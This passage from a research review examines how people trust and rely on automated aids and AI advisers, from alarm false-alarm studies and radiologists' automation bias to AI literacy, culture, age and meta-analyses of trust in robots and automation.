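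Jieun Lee repeated Muir and Moray's experiment with 12 male students, three of whom let the plant crash, leaving nine in the analysis. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust in the pump averaged 83 when its display was accurate and 75 when the display had a varying error. Errors in the pump's control had no significant effect on overall trust. With nine people, this is weak evidence that control errors don't affect trust, and the varying control error, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, may have been hard to notice. From the beginning, the students' trust depended mainly on how dependable they thought the pump was, whereas the trust of Muir and Moray's operators had at first depended on faith. Jieun Lee suggests that three decades of everyday automation may have changed what people expect of a machine.

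The evidence is also mixed on whether distrust spreads from one function or machine to another. Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of a component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), participants monitored two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid, and an unreliable drone reduced their trust in and use of a perfectly reliable one. People doing several tasks at once may be unable to track each machine's reliability separately. Jieun Lee's students, by comparison, completed between eight and 17 training sessions before the experiment. Repeating Jackson's experiment with the same amount of training would test this explanation.

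### False alarms and misses

The designer of an alarm has to choose how much evidence of a fault should set it off. Lowering this threshold produces more false alarms but fewer misses. If false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance in the narrow sense, the designer can set the threshold to protect one or the other.

Wickens and colleagues compared two alerts that were both 60 per cent reliable. Over ten system failures, the first gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the second missed three failures and gave one false alarm. Pilots knew which kind of error to expect. The experiment also included a perfect alert and a group with no alert at all, and an eye tracker recorded where the pilots looked:

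| | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of gaze on the gauges, low workload | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Ground targets found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Pilots whose alert missed most failures looked at the gauges as quickly after an alert as pilots whose alert was perfect, so the misses had not reduced their compliance. But they checked the gauges more than pilots who had no alert, and they tended to find fewer targets on the ground. Pilots whose alert often gave false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert. Their alert went off for nine of the ten failures, yet when busy they detected fewer than half of the failures, while pilots without any alert detected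 92 per cent.

False alarms also seem to have reduced reliance. The alert that gave them rarely missed a failure, so pilots could have ignored the gauges while it was silent, but they looked at the gauges about as much as pilots with no alert.

Some of these differences are uncertain. Although 39 pilots took part, the main statistical tests cover about 30, with seven or eight in each group, and the gap between 42 and 58 per cent is significant only on a one-sided test. Wickens and colleagues also compare response times with the times of first looks to estimate that pilots spent 7.5 seconds double-checking the gauges after a doubtful alert. The comparison is rough. Pilots with no alert responded after 11.5 seconds on average but first looked after 19, so the two averages probably cover different failures.

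Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran an experiment with many more errors. Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they monitored a gauge that required mental arithmetic. The gauge went out of range in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One alarm caught every failure but sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one, while another never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both were again 60 per cent reliable.

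Dixon and colleagues measured joystick errors before any failure or alarm had occurred. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms but never missed a failure had an average error of 243, compared with 182 for students whose alarm missed failures and roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect alarm or no alarm. The first group had no reason to watch the gauge and could have steered as well as students with a perfect alarm. False alarms therefore reduced both reliance and compliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

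False alarms also did more harm to the students' monitoring. Their accuracy at detecting failures, measured by *d*′, was 3.0 with no alarm and 2.0 with the alarm prone to false alarms. The students could in principle have ignored the bad alarm and done as well as without one, so the drop suggests that the false alarms distracted them or confused their judgement. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a study of automation reliability and task difficulty, cites a reliability threshold of 70 to 75 per cent, below which an aid may be worse than none.

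The students still paid attention to the alarm, but they seem to have checked most alarms before they acted. They agreed with 93 per cent of true alarms and 35 per cent of false ones, and they took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.4 seconds for students whose alarm missed failures but gave no false alarms.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may reduce reliance because they are more noticeable than missed failures. A person hears a false alarm at once but may learn of a missed failure only at the end of the trial, or never. People may then conclude that the machine is generally bad, without distinguishing between the two kinds of error. Alternatively, the sounds themselves may interrupt people.

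*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports a drone experiment relevant to the first explanation. Sixty-eight people used an imperfect collision-avoidance aid whose false alarms and misses were designed to be equally noticeable. Both kinds of error reduced trust by similar amounts. Compliance was higher with the aid that missed collisions, and reliance was higher with the aid that gave false alarms, as the simple division predicts. This fits the idea that false alarms did more general damage in earlier experiments because people noticed them more. But the tasks also differed between experiments, so a stronger test would vary how noticeable the errors are within one experiment.

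The timing of errors also affects trust. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* used a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision-avoidance system and found that people trusted the system less, and thought it less reliable, when its errors were more recent. Operators can therefore trust two systems differently even when both have made the same number of errors.

### Showing people how reliable the machine is

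Showing people the data behind a machine's advice might help if they misjudge its reliability. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments, in which 208 and 163 people decided whether a school should close because of snow. They used an automated forecast that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable, with or without raw weather data. Higher reliability increased trust, dependence and accuracy. The raw data seemed to help most when reliability was lower, but this was only a trend. People tended to depend on the more reliable forecast less than they should have.

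Earlier experiments disagree about this interaction. Short reviews two that found none, one in which more information about the machine weakened the effect of reliability on trust, and one in which it strengthened the effect. Such conflicts are unsurprising when samples are small. In an experiment with two factors at two levels each and *n* people in each of the four groups, the standard errors are:

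standard error of a main effect = σ/√*n*

standard error of an interaction = 2σ/√*n*

Here σ is the typical spread between people, and a standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves a result. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect requires four times as many people. An experiment large enough to show that reliability matters can therefore be much too small to show under which conditions it matters more.

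People may also fail to act on information they can see. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), 116 people used a simulated drone to inspect images of roads for potholes. At each checkpoint they could look for themselves or use the drone's automatic inspection, which was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather and 50 per cent in bad. An indicator on the screen always showed its current reliability. The images were clear enough that people could expect to be right more than 75 per cent of the time by eye, yet those who got no further prompt did not change their behaviour when they were relying on the drone too much. Simple warning cues that appeared only when the software detected overreliance improved people's choices.

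This resembles the skilled operator in the fog, whose trust fell more slowly than the machine's ability. Effort is another possible explanation. With *p* at 0.50 and *q* at 0.75, under the rule for sensible reliance, participants should rely on the drone whenever checking by hand is more than a quarter as bad as making a mistake. A missed pothole in an online simulation harms nobody, so some participants may have preferred to avoid the effort. The warning may have worked by reminding them that accuracy was the point of the task.

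### Workload and task difficulty

Patton found in three experiments that a harder task gives an operator more reason to use automation only if the operator notices that it is harder. Making the warehouse task harder did not change how much people used the automation. It did not change their self-confidence either, so the comparison that is supposed to guide the choice between manual and automatic control was much the same in both versions.

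In the second experiment, people had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation differed between the easiest level and the hardest. Patton measured trust and self-confidence only at the end, so the experiment could not show whether either changed with difficulty. In the third, people did the same task but also reported how difficult they found it. Perceived workload and changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence both influenced their use of the automation.

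A study can vary a task's difficulty without the operator feeling any change. If the operator's reliance on the system stays the same, the researcher needs ratings of workload and self-confidence to tell whether the operator felt the change and ignored it or never felt it.

High workload may also weaken the connection between trust and behaviour. Short cites a 2025 study by Ku and colleagues in which trust predicted dependence better when workload was low than when it was high. The few earlier studies conflicted on whether busy operators use machines regardless of how much they trust them, and this result adds some support to the idea that they do.

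### Risk and time pressure

In a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues, a robot guided each participant to a room, and for half of them it did so poorly. Minutes later a fire alarm sounded and artificial smoke filled the corridor. The robot directed people to an unfamiliar exit instead of the way they had come in, and all 26 participants followed it, including those it had guided poorly. In smaller follow-up tests the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

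The result doesn't establish that the earlier mistakes had no influence. Everyone followed the robot, so any underlying difference between the two groups would have been hidden. The sample was also small. If only 80 per cent of people would follow a robot they had seen fail, all 13 people in a group would still follow it about one time in 18.

The experiment also does not show that danger made people more willing to follow the robot, because Robinette and colleagues did not give a comparison group the same choice of exits without the alarm and smoke. The participants may have trusted the robot, assumed that someone had programmed it for emergencies, or doubted that a university would put them in real danger. These explanations lead to different advice. If people follow a robot because it looks official, a designer could make it signal clearly when it has broken down. But people who doubt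 the danger might behave quite differently in a real fire.

*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a 2016 review, reports that people tend to over-rely on automation more when the workload is high and the consequences are serious, but the U.S. Air Force document predicts that airmen will delegate more when a mistake could do less harm. Both could be right, because serious situations are often busy, and the workload may increase reliance even if the danger itself reduces it. A factorial experiment could separate the two effects by varying the workload and the penalty for mistakes independently.

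Time pressure is similarly hard to separate from workload. In the drone experiment by Wickens and colleagues, every failure lasted 30 seconds, after which the screen flashed red. Busy pilots with frequent false alarms took 23 seconds on average to respond, and those with a perfect alert took five. If the limit had been 15 seconds and behaviour had stayed the same, the first group would have missed many more failures and the second hardly any more.

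But people probably would change their behaviour. Pilots who double-check alerts might stop checking and comply with more alerts, both true and false, or they might ignore the alerts altogether. Only an experiment that varied the limit and kept the rest of the task the same could show which. Okamura and Yamada's participants faced a milder version of this choice, because the automatic inspection was quicker than studying a dark and foggy image.

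### Objections to laboratory experiments, and replies

Critics often object that the participants are students. Wickens and colleagues did recruit student pilots, and Dixon and colleagues recruited undergraduates. Ingram (2023), in *Calibrating trust between humans and artificial intelligence systems*, reports the opposite concern from Pak and colleagues, who think many early studies used highly trained people, often from the military, whose organisational culture may affect their attitudes to trust and teamwork. In either case, a comparison between conditions can still be fair, provided that the experimenters assign participants to machines at random. The size of the effect may not carry over to other groups, which is one reason to compare operators of different backgrounds directly.

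Small groups are also a problem, because seven or eight pilots per condition are enough to detect an 18-second delay but not a subtle interaction between factors. Online experiments can be far larger, such as one in which 1,053 people approved commands from AI agents, but researchers give up control over participants' surroundings and attention.

Participants usually use the system for only a short time. The 80 trials that Dixon and colleagues analysed lasted 40 minutes in total, whereas a pilot may use the same autopilot for years. The pasteurisation studies are less open to this objection because the operators trained until they were skilled. Muir and Moray found that, with a few exceptions, trust changed very little with experience, but their operators had weeks of experience at most.

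The lack of real danger is harder to remedy, since no experimenter may put people at serious risk. Dixon and colleagues paid bonuses for good performance, and Robinette and colleagues used smoke. Both give people a reason to care, but losing a bonus is a much smaller loss (*L*) than crashing an aircraft. Under the rule for sensible reliance, people with more to lose should demand a better machine, so laboratory participants may rely on poor automation more readily than professionals would.

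Finally, the machines in these experiments fail far more often than machines in actual use. Dixon and colleagues included many more errors than earlier studies, in which each person typically met only two or three of the main type. They say that this, along with a more sensitive measure of performance on the other task, gave them a better opportunity to examine how reliance and compliance are related. Wickens and colleagues add that experts on the U.S. Army's Hunter and Shadow drones considered relatively frequent system failures plausible.

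An alarm can also have a low overall error rate even though most of its warnings are false. Suppose an alarm detects 99 per cent of failures and stays silent in 99 per cent of normal periods, and one period in 1,000 contains a failure. In a million periods it gives 990 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. The alarm is right 99 per cent of the time overall, but an operator who hears it has only a 9 per cent chance of finding a real failure. For the students in the experiment whose alarm was prone to false alarms, that chance was 56 per cent, which is higher than in many workplaces.

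This reply does not cover misses. The alarm in the illustration misses ten failures in a million periods, so an operator might work for years without encountering a miss. The students encountered 32 misses in under an hour and knew to expect them. Their extra glances at the gauge show how people respond to misses they know about, but may not reliably predict how someone behaves when their machine has never missed a failure.

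## Experiments that compare operators of different backgrounds

Experimenters can randomly assign the alarm a pilot gets, but not the pilot's years of experience. Studies of operator background therefore compare people who already differ, usually in several ways at once. In Riley's experiment, for example, the pilots were probably older than the students as well as more used to automation.

Researchers can randomly assign some parts of an operator's background, such as a course on how AI works, fifty hours with a machine, or a run of failures, but not age, nationality or career.

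### Four meanings of "experience"

An experienced operator may be good at the task, know a lot about AI, have spent many hours with the system, or have seen it fail. Each kind of experience should affect reliance differently.

Skill at the task raises *q*, the operator's own chance of being right, so a skilled operator should rely on the machine less overall. Skill also helps the operator judge each piece of advice. A radiologist who recognises a shadow as a normal blood vessel can reject a wrong suggestion about it and still accept the next suggestion.

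Knowledge of AI leaves *q* unchanged, but it should help the operator estimate *p*, the machine's chance of being right, more accurately and recognize where the machine is weak. The effect on reliance depends on what the operator believed before. Someone who thought computers don't make mistakes should rely less on an image classifier after learning how such classifiers fail, while someone who thought the classifier was a gimmick should rely on it more.

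As operators spend more hours with a particular system, their trust should also better match how well it has performed. They also become quicker at using it, which makes relying on it more attractive. Usage records of AI coding agents cover far more hours than most experiments can.

Operators with equal hours of experience may have seen different numbers of failures. If each job has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failure, about 37 per cent of operators will see no failure in their first 100 jobs, and 26 per cent will see two or more. Those who have seen failures should trust the machine less, ideally only in conditions like those in which it failed. But a bad experience with one product may also affect trust in another. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study, recorded radiologists' experience with AI tools and with reading mammograms separately. A senior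 radiologist had told the researchers that many colleagues had bad experiences with earlier computer-aided detection and might distrust a new AI for that reason.

All four usually increase over a career, and some can raise reliance while others lower it. A study that records only years in the profession could therefore find no effect even if each of them affected reliance.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

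In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, reported an experiment with 27 radiologists, who graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The radiologists gave the right grade this often:

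| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that made an image seem more suspicious than it was. Their average bias score for these suggestions was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

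Experience clearly reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, perhaps because the very experienced radiologists relied less on all suggestions, or perhaps because they were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, which seems to favour the second explanation. However, the very experienced radiologists may have needed less help to reach that level.

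The two explanations can be separated if one knows how often each group would have been right without suggestions. Call this share *a*. Let *h* be the share of their own mistakes that radiologists correct when the suggestion is right, and *f* the share of their own right answers that they abandon when it is wrong. If the mammograms with right and wrong suggestions were equally difficult, then:

accuracy with a right suggestion = *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*

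accuracy with a wrong suggestion = *a*(1 − *f*)

Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged having made no comparison with unaided reading, so *a* is unknown. The table shows what their results would imply under three assumptions:

| Radiologists | Assumed unaided accuracy (*a*) | Own mistakes corrected (*h*) | Own right answers abandoned (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
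| Inexperienced | 50% | 59% | 60% |
| Very experienced | 60% | 56% | 24% |
| Very experienced | 70% | 41% | 35% |

If the very experienced radiologists would have been right 60 per cent of the time without suggestions, they relied on correct suggestions almost as much as the inexperienced radiologists did and on wrong ones far less, so they were much better at telling the two apart. If they would have been right 70 per cent of the time, they relied less on both kinds than the inexperienced radiologists did, and most of their advantage came from this lower reliance and their greater knowledge.

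*Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The experiment also made the system look perfect before it began to fail in 30 per cent of cases.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided reading. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, once with AI and once without. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of the scans with false AI findings as unremarkable when reading without AI, but only 23 per cent when reading with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced ones.

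These figures suggest that very experienced readers can resist false alarms completely, but they don't show whether the same readers also ignored the AI when it was right. The groups were also tiny, with only 30 ratings behind each percentage, which would mean three readers per group if the groups were of equal size. If individual readers' rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average of three readers has a standard error of 15/√3, or about 9 points, even if each reads thousands of scans. With 30 readers it would be less than 3 points, but few hospitals have 30 very experienced specialists available for a study.

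Skill at reading an image also may not prevent a wrong AI estimate from influencing the decision that follows. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw breast images with wrong AI estimates of risk. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they had graded correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. They gave a wrong grade but chose the right management in 4.3 per cent of evaluations. A study that measured only the grades would have missed most of this influence.

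### Knowledge of AI in an aircraft-identification task

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied knowledge of AI in a much larger sample, about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants looked briefly at a partly hidden aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own military or to an enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The 2022 survey used scripted advice, so the results measure how people responded to the label "AI" at that time, not the quality of any model.

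Horowitz and Kahn expected a curve. People who know nothing about AI should be wary of it, people who know a little should be overconfident in it, and people who know a lot should judge it better. This adapts the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding. The researchers' statistical model gave these chances that someone would change their answer after AI advice:

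| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming and use of AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern supports the prediction that reliance first rises and then falls as background in AI increases. The upper end is uncertain because very few participants had a strong background in AI. Only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

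It is also unclear from these figures whether the most knowledgeable people relied on the AI appropriately. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right, so with two possible answers it was no more accurate than a coin toss. Participants did not know this, and some read that the AI had been extensively tested. Switching answers less often was appropriate with this advice but would have been a mistake with an accurate classifier.

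Whether people switched in the right cases is better evidence. Among people who had done badly in five practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent at the lowest level of AI background to nearly 70 per cent at the highest. Those with more AI background may have been better at judging when to follow the AI, but they may also have been better at the task in ways the practice score did not measure.

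Task skill mattered as well. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people who got every round right. Skilled participants switched about 20 per cent of the time when they read that the AI had been thoroughly tested and 16 per cent when they read that it was still in testing, while people with low practice scores switched at similar rates in both cases.

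### West Point cadets and the public

In 2025 the same task went to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 members of the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The last two rows give percentages of all the easier trials with AI advice:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
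| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| AI background, from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Women | 57% | 28% |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch after right advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18 per cent of the time and the cadets 8 per cent, after adjusting for AI background, practice score, age and sex. The two groups reported almost the same trust in AI, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown this difference. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when they read that it was still in testing, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

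Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as rejection of correct advice and conclude that the cadets were no better at accepting it. But judging by the number of trials, the row seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had no reason to switch. If 702 people each did five easier trials and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be 1,560 such trials, close to the 1,592 the researchers report.

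Suppose both groups kept their first answer in 90 of 100 trials with right advice. If the cadets' first answers were right in 75 of the 100 and the public's in 55, the cadets corrected 10 of their 25 mistakes and the public only 10 of their 45. The cadets would then have been better at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios, which use only trials in which the first answer and the advice disagreed, would show whether the cadets were better at both.

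The cause of the cadets' advantage is harder to establish. Kahn and colleagues think military training and education about AI may be responsible, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were mostly men, attended one American institution and were much better than the public at recognising the aircraft. They also all answered in 2025, whereas the public all answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Statistical adjustment can help with sex and practice scores, but not with the date, because the two groups have no year in common. Kahn and colleagues doubt that the average person's understanding of AI has changed much since 2022, which a new survey of the public could check.

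If training did help, the next step would be to randomly assign cadets to take the AI course either before or after the test. That would show how the course affects people who have already chosen an army career, but not how it would affect anyone else.

### Self-rated AI literacy and personality

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that people who considered themselves more literate in AI relied more on a chatbot. The experiment asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to decide whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. Participants then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again. The assistant's tone was either warm or neutral, and for some participants it tailored its explanations to their work, studies and hobbies.

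Between 54 and 60 per cent of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, whichever version of the assistant they had. Of those who had first rejected it, 9.5 per cent later approved it. Since everyone talked to an assistant, the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their decision just by thinking again. However, the difference between the two figures suggests that the assistant had a large influence.

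Higher self-rated AI literacy predicted more of this reliance (standardised coefficient β = 0.176). Someone with a 50 per cent chance of rejecting the budget would have a chance of roughly 59 per cent if their literacy were one standard deviation higher. Yet people with higher self-rated literacy rated the assistant's competence slightly lower. Yazan and colleagues offer two untested explanations: these people may have overestimated their ability to judge the assistant's arguments, or they may have followed them strategically without thinking highly of the assistant.

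Participants had rated their own familiarity with seven AI terms, and these ratings may reflect confidence as much as knowledge. This is a serious concern, given the earlier finding that self-rated AI literacy hardly correlates with test scores. Yazan and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Tully, Longoni and Appel, in which people who scored lower on objective tests of AI literacy were more receptive to AI.

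The result could still fit Horowitz and Kahn's curve. Average self-rated literacy was only 2.26 out of 5, so many participants may have been on the rising part of the curve, where reliance increases with knowledge. Testing this would require measuring literacy with an objective quiz and including enough experts to see whether reliance eventually falls.

The experiment also does not show that the more literate participants relied too much on the assistant. The budget decision had no right answer, so following the assistant was neither a mistake nor an improvement. A similar experiment in which the assistant was sometimes demonstrably wrong could show whether literacy makes people more open to all arguments or only to good ones.

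Personality also affected trust and reliance differently. Agreeable people, who tend to be cooperative and considerate, trusted the assistant more but were less likely to follow it (β = −0.142). Yazan and colleagues think they may have preferred to stay with the experts. Conscientious people also trusted the assistant more, but conscientiousness did not significantly predict their decisions. A company that selected operators with a personality test could therefore end up with people who trust its software more but don't rely on it more.

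### Culture

Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, compared people from three countries as they used route-planning software. One version highlighted conflicts between paths and left the rerouting to the person. A second detected conflicts itself and prompted the person to approve rerouting. A third did the same but also showed the conflict that led to each prompt.

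Chien and colleagues studied 120 people each from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, which they chose to represent dignity, face and honour cultures respectively. People in a dignity culture tend to regard a person's worth as inherent. In a face culture, worth depends more on one's standing in a social order, and in an honour culture, on a reputation that one has to defend. The researchers predicted that the groups would differ in how readily they trusted automation, and report that the results confirmed the expected cultural effects.

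They also propose that people decide mainly from what the software shows them, and rely on trust when it shows too little. If so, cultural differences in readiness to trust should matter most when the software requests a reroute without showing why. A designer could then reduce the differences between countries by showing the conflict, without trying to change anyone's attitude to machines.

The comparison is stronger evidence that the groups differ than that culture causes the differences. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that the American, Taiwanese and Turkish students may have differed in computer skills or experience with automation. They also had no validated measure of how strongly each participant held the values of the culture they represented. Because the study included only one country of each cultural type, researchers cannot separate the effect of an honour culture from the effects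 of anything else particular to Turkey. To attribute the differences to culture, they would need several countries of each type, or a measure of each person's values that predicted reliance within a country.

Two other studies by the group concern trust more than reliance. *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) used a questionnaire validated across cultures to track how trust changed over time in the three types of culture. *Relation between trust attitudes towards automation, Hofstede's cultural dimensions and big five* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) found that individual differences significantly affected reported trust in all three countries, so nationality alone is not enough to predict an operator's trust.

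Horowitz and Kahn instead adjusted for each country's average rate of switching, so the curve for AI background cannot simply reflect countries with more knowledge of AI relying on it more or less.

### Age

The nine-country experiment found almost no effect of age on reliance among participants aged 18 to 93, although MITRE's example of the parking car suggests that younger people rely on machines more. In the analysis of responses to AI advice, the estimated change in switching per year of age rounds to 0.000, so it was less than 0.0005. A 65-year-old would therefore differ from a 25-year-old by less than two percentage points, whereas men and women differed by about 3.5 points.

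This estimate adjusts for education and practice scores. If older people did worse in practice and relied on the advice more for that reason, the adjustment would remove that part of the effect. The model also assumes that the effect of age is linear, so it could miss a pattern in which the youngest and oldest adults are alike but differ from those in between. People over 80 who answer online surveys may also be unusually comfortable with computers.

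Szabó, Őrsi and Csukonyi (2024), in *Robots for surgeons?*, surveyed 197 people and also found no significant correlation between age and willingness to have an operation in which the surgeon uses a robot. The respondents' average age was only 29, however, and saying yes on a questionnaire is easier than having the operation.

Neither study had people operate a machine themselves, a task in which eyesight, reaction time and years of manual experience could all matter. To test MITRE's example, researchers could have younger and older drivers use the same car, measure how well each parks without help, and then record who uses the parking function. If the older drivers used it less only because they parked better, their age would not be the reason.

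## Pooled results: how large each influence is

An experiment with eight pilots in each group is too small to rank the influences on trust. A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from many studies, so their chance errors partly cancel out. In an early meta-analysis of trust in robots, the robot's performance had the strongest association with trust, and characteristics of the person had little effect. Later analyses only partly support the result for performance and cast doubt on the result for personal characteristics.

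### How the pooling works

Researchers first convert every result to the same scale, usually *r* or *d*. They then average the results, giving more weight to larger or more precise studies:

pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights

Suppose three experiments compare trust in a reliable parking system with trust in an unreliable one. The values of *d* are 1.1 with 20 drivers, 0.5 with 80 and 0.3 with 100. The plain average is 0.63, but weighting by the number of drivers gives 92/200, or 0.46.

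The three results may differ by chance or because the drivers and cars differed. If the differences are real, an average can be precise and still predict the next study poorly. In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) pooled 36 effects from 21 studies of robots. The average *g*, a version of *d* adjusted for small samples, was 0.36. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average ran from 0.13 to 0.59. The prediction interval, the range in which a new study's effect is likely to lie, ran from −0.74 to 1.45. The average effect was almost certainly positive, but a new study could easily find a large effect in either direction.

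A meta-analysis is also limited to studies that report enough figures. McKenna and colleagues shortlisted 85 articles but could use only 21. If researchers report their figures more fully when they find an effect, the pooled averages will be too high.

### The 2011 analysis of trust in robots

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Hancock and colleagues, draws on 29 empirical studies published between 1996 and 2010. Ten provided usable correlations and 11 provided usable experimental comparisons. The meta-analysis includes only studies that involved a robot and measured trust as an outcome, so it leaves out research on decision aids.

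They divided robot factors into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as personality, closeness and resemblance to a human. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Factor | Correlational studies | *r* | Experimental studies | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, all factors | 8 | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.31) | 8 | 0.67 (0.48 to 0.85) |
| Robot performance | 5 | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 2 | 0.71 |
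| Robot attributes | 5 | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | 8 | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| Environment | 4 | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 5 | 0.47 (0.23 to 0.71) |
| Human factors | 7 | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.19) | 2 | −0.02 |

Performance has the largest estimate in both kinds of study. The experimental estimate comes from two studies, which found effects of 0.71 and 0.74. These effects are close, but two studies are too few to show how much the effect varies between robots and tasks.

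The estimate for human factors is much weaker evidence, because one of its two studies found almost no effect (0.01) and the other found a large negative one (−0.88). To give the pooled estimate of −0.02, the first study must have about 97 per cent of the weight. If the weights followed sample size, the second study would have had only about seven of the 202 participants. Equal weights would have given −0.44, which is close in size to the effect of the environment.

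Hancock and colleagues warn against concluding that human characteristics are unimportant. They found few studies of operators' training, experience, self-confidence or workload, and suggest that the lack of findings may be due to how little research had been done. They count workload as a human factor and culture as an environmental one, so their categories only partly match a division into circumstances, environment and operator background.

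According to the paper's text, the confidence interval for the correlation between the environment and trust includes zero, but the interval in its table runs from 0.02 to 0.20. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because a correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in trust.

A bigger problem is how much the correlations for performance differed from one another. Hancock and colleagues report a variance of 0.43 among the five studies, which is a standard deviation of about 0.66 on a scale that runs only from −1 to 1. Sampling error explains about 3 per cent of this variance. Their narrow interval of 0.25 to 0.43 does not seem to allow for such large differences. A rough calculation that does allow for them is:

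standard error = √(0.43/5) = 0.29

interval = 0.34 ± 1.96 × 0.29, or about −0.23 to 0.91

The same calculation for the environment gives an interval of about −0.2 to 0.4. The two intervals overlap too much for these correlations to show which influence is stronger.

### Automation in general

The same research group then extended its analysis from robots to all automation. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer et al., 2016) pooled 164 comparisons between groups or conditions from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. There were still too few effects to estimate the influence of the environment.

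To put the results of both analyses on one scale, *d* or *g* can be converted to *r*. For two groups of equal size:

*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4)

| Analysis | Machine | Human factors | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues, correlations | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Hancock and colleagues, experiments | 0.32 | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| Schaefer and colleagues, correlations | 0.41 | 0.16 | too few |
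| Schaefer and colleagues, comparisons | 0.26 | 0.24 | too few |

In the comparisons that Schaefer and colleagues pooled, human factors mattered almost as much as the machine (0.49 and 0.53 before conversion). The finding that human factors have no effect therefore did not hold in a larger collection of studies. The correlations are still much larger for the machine than for human factors. The two kinds of result may differ because comparisons often involve contrasting groups, such as novices and experts, while correlations are usually calculated across people who are more alike.

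### Updates on robots and AI

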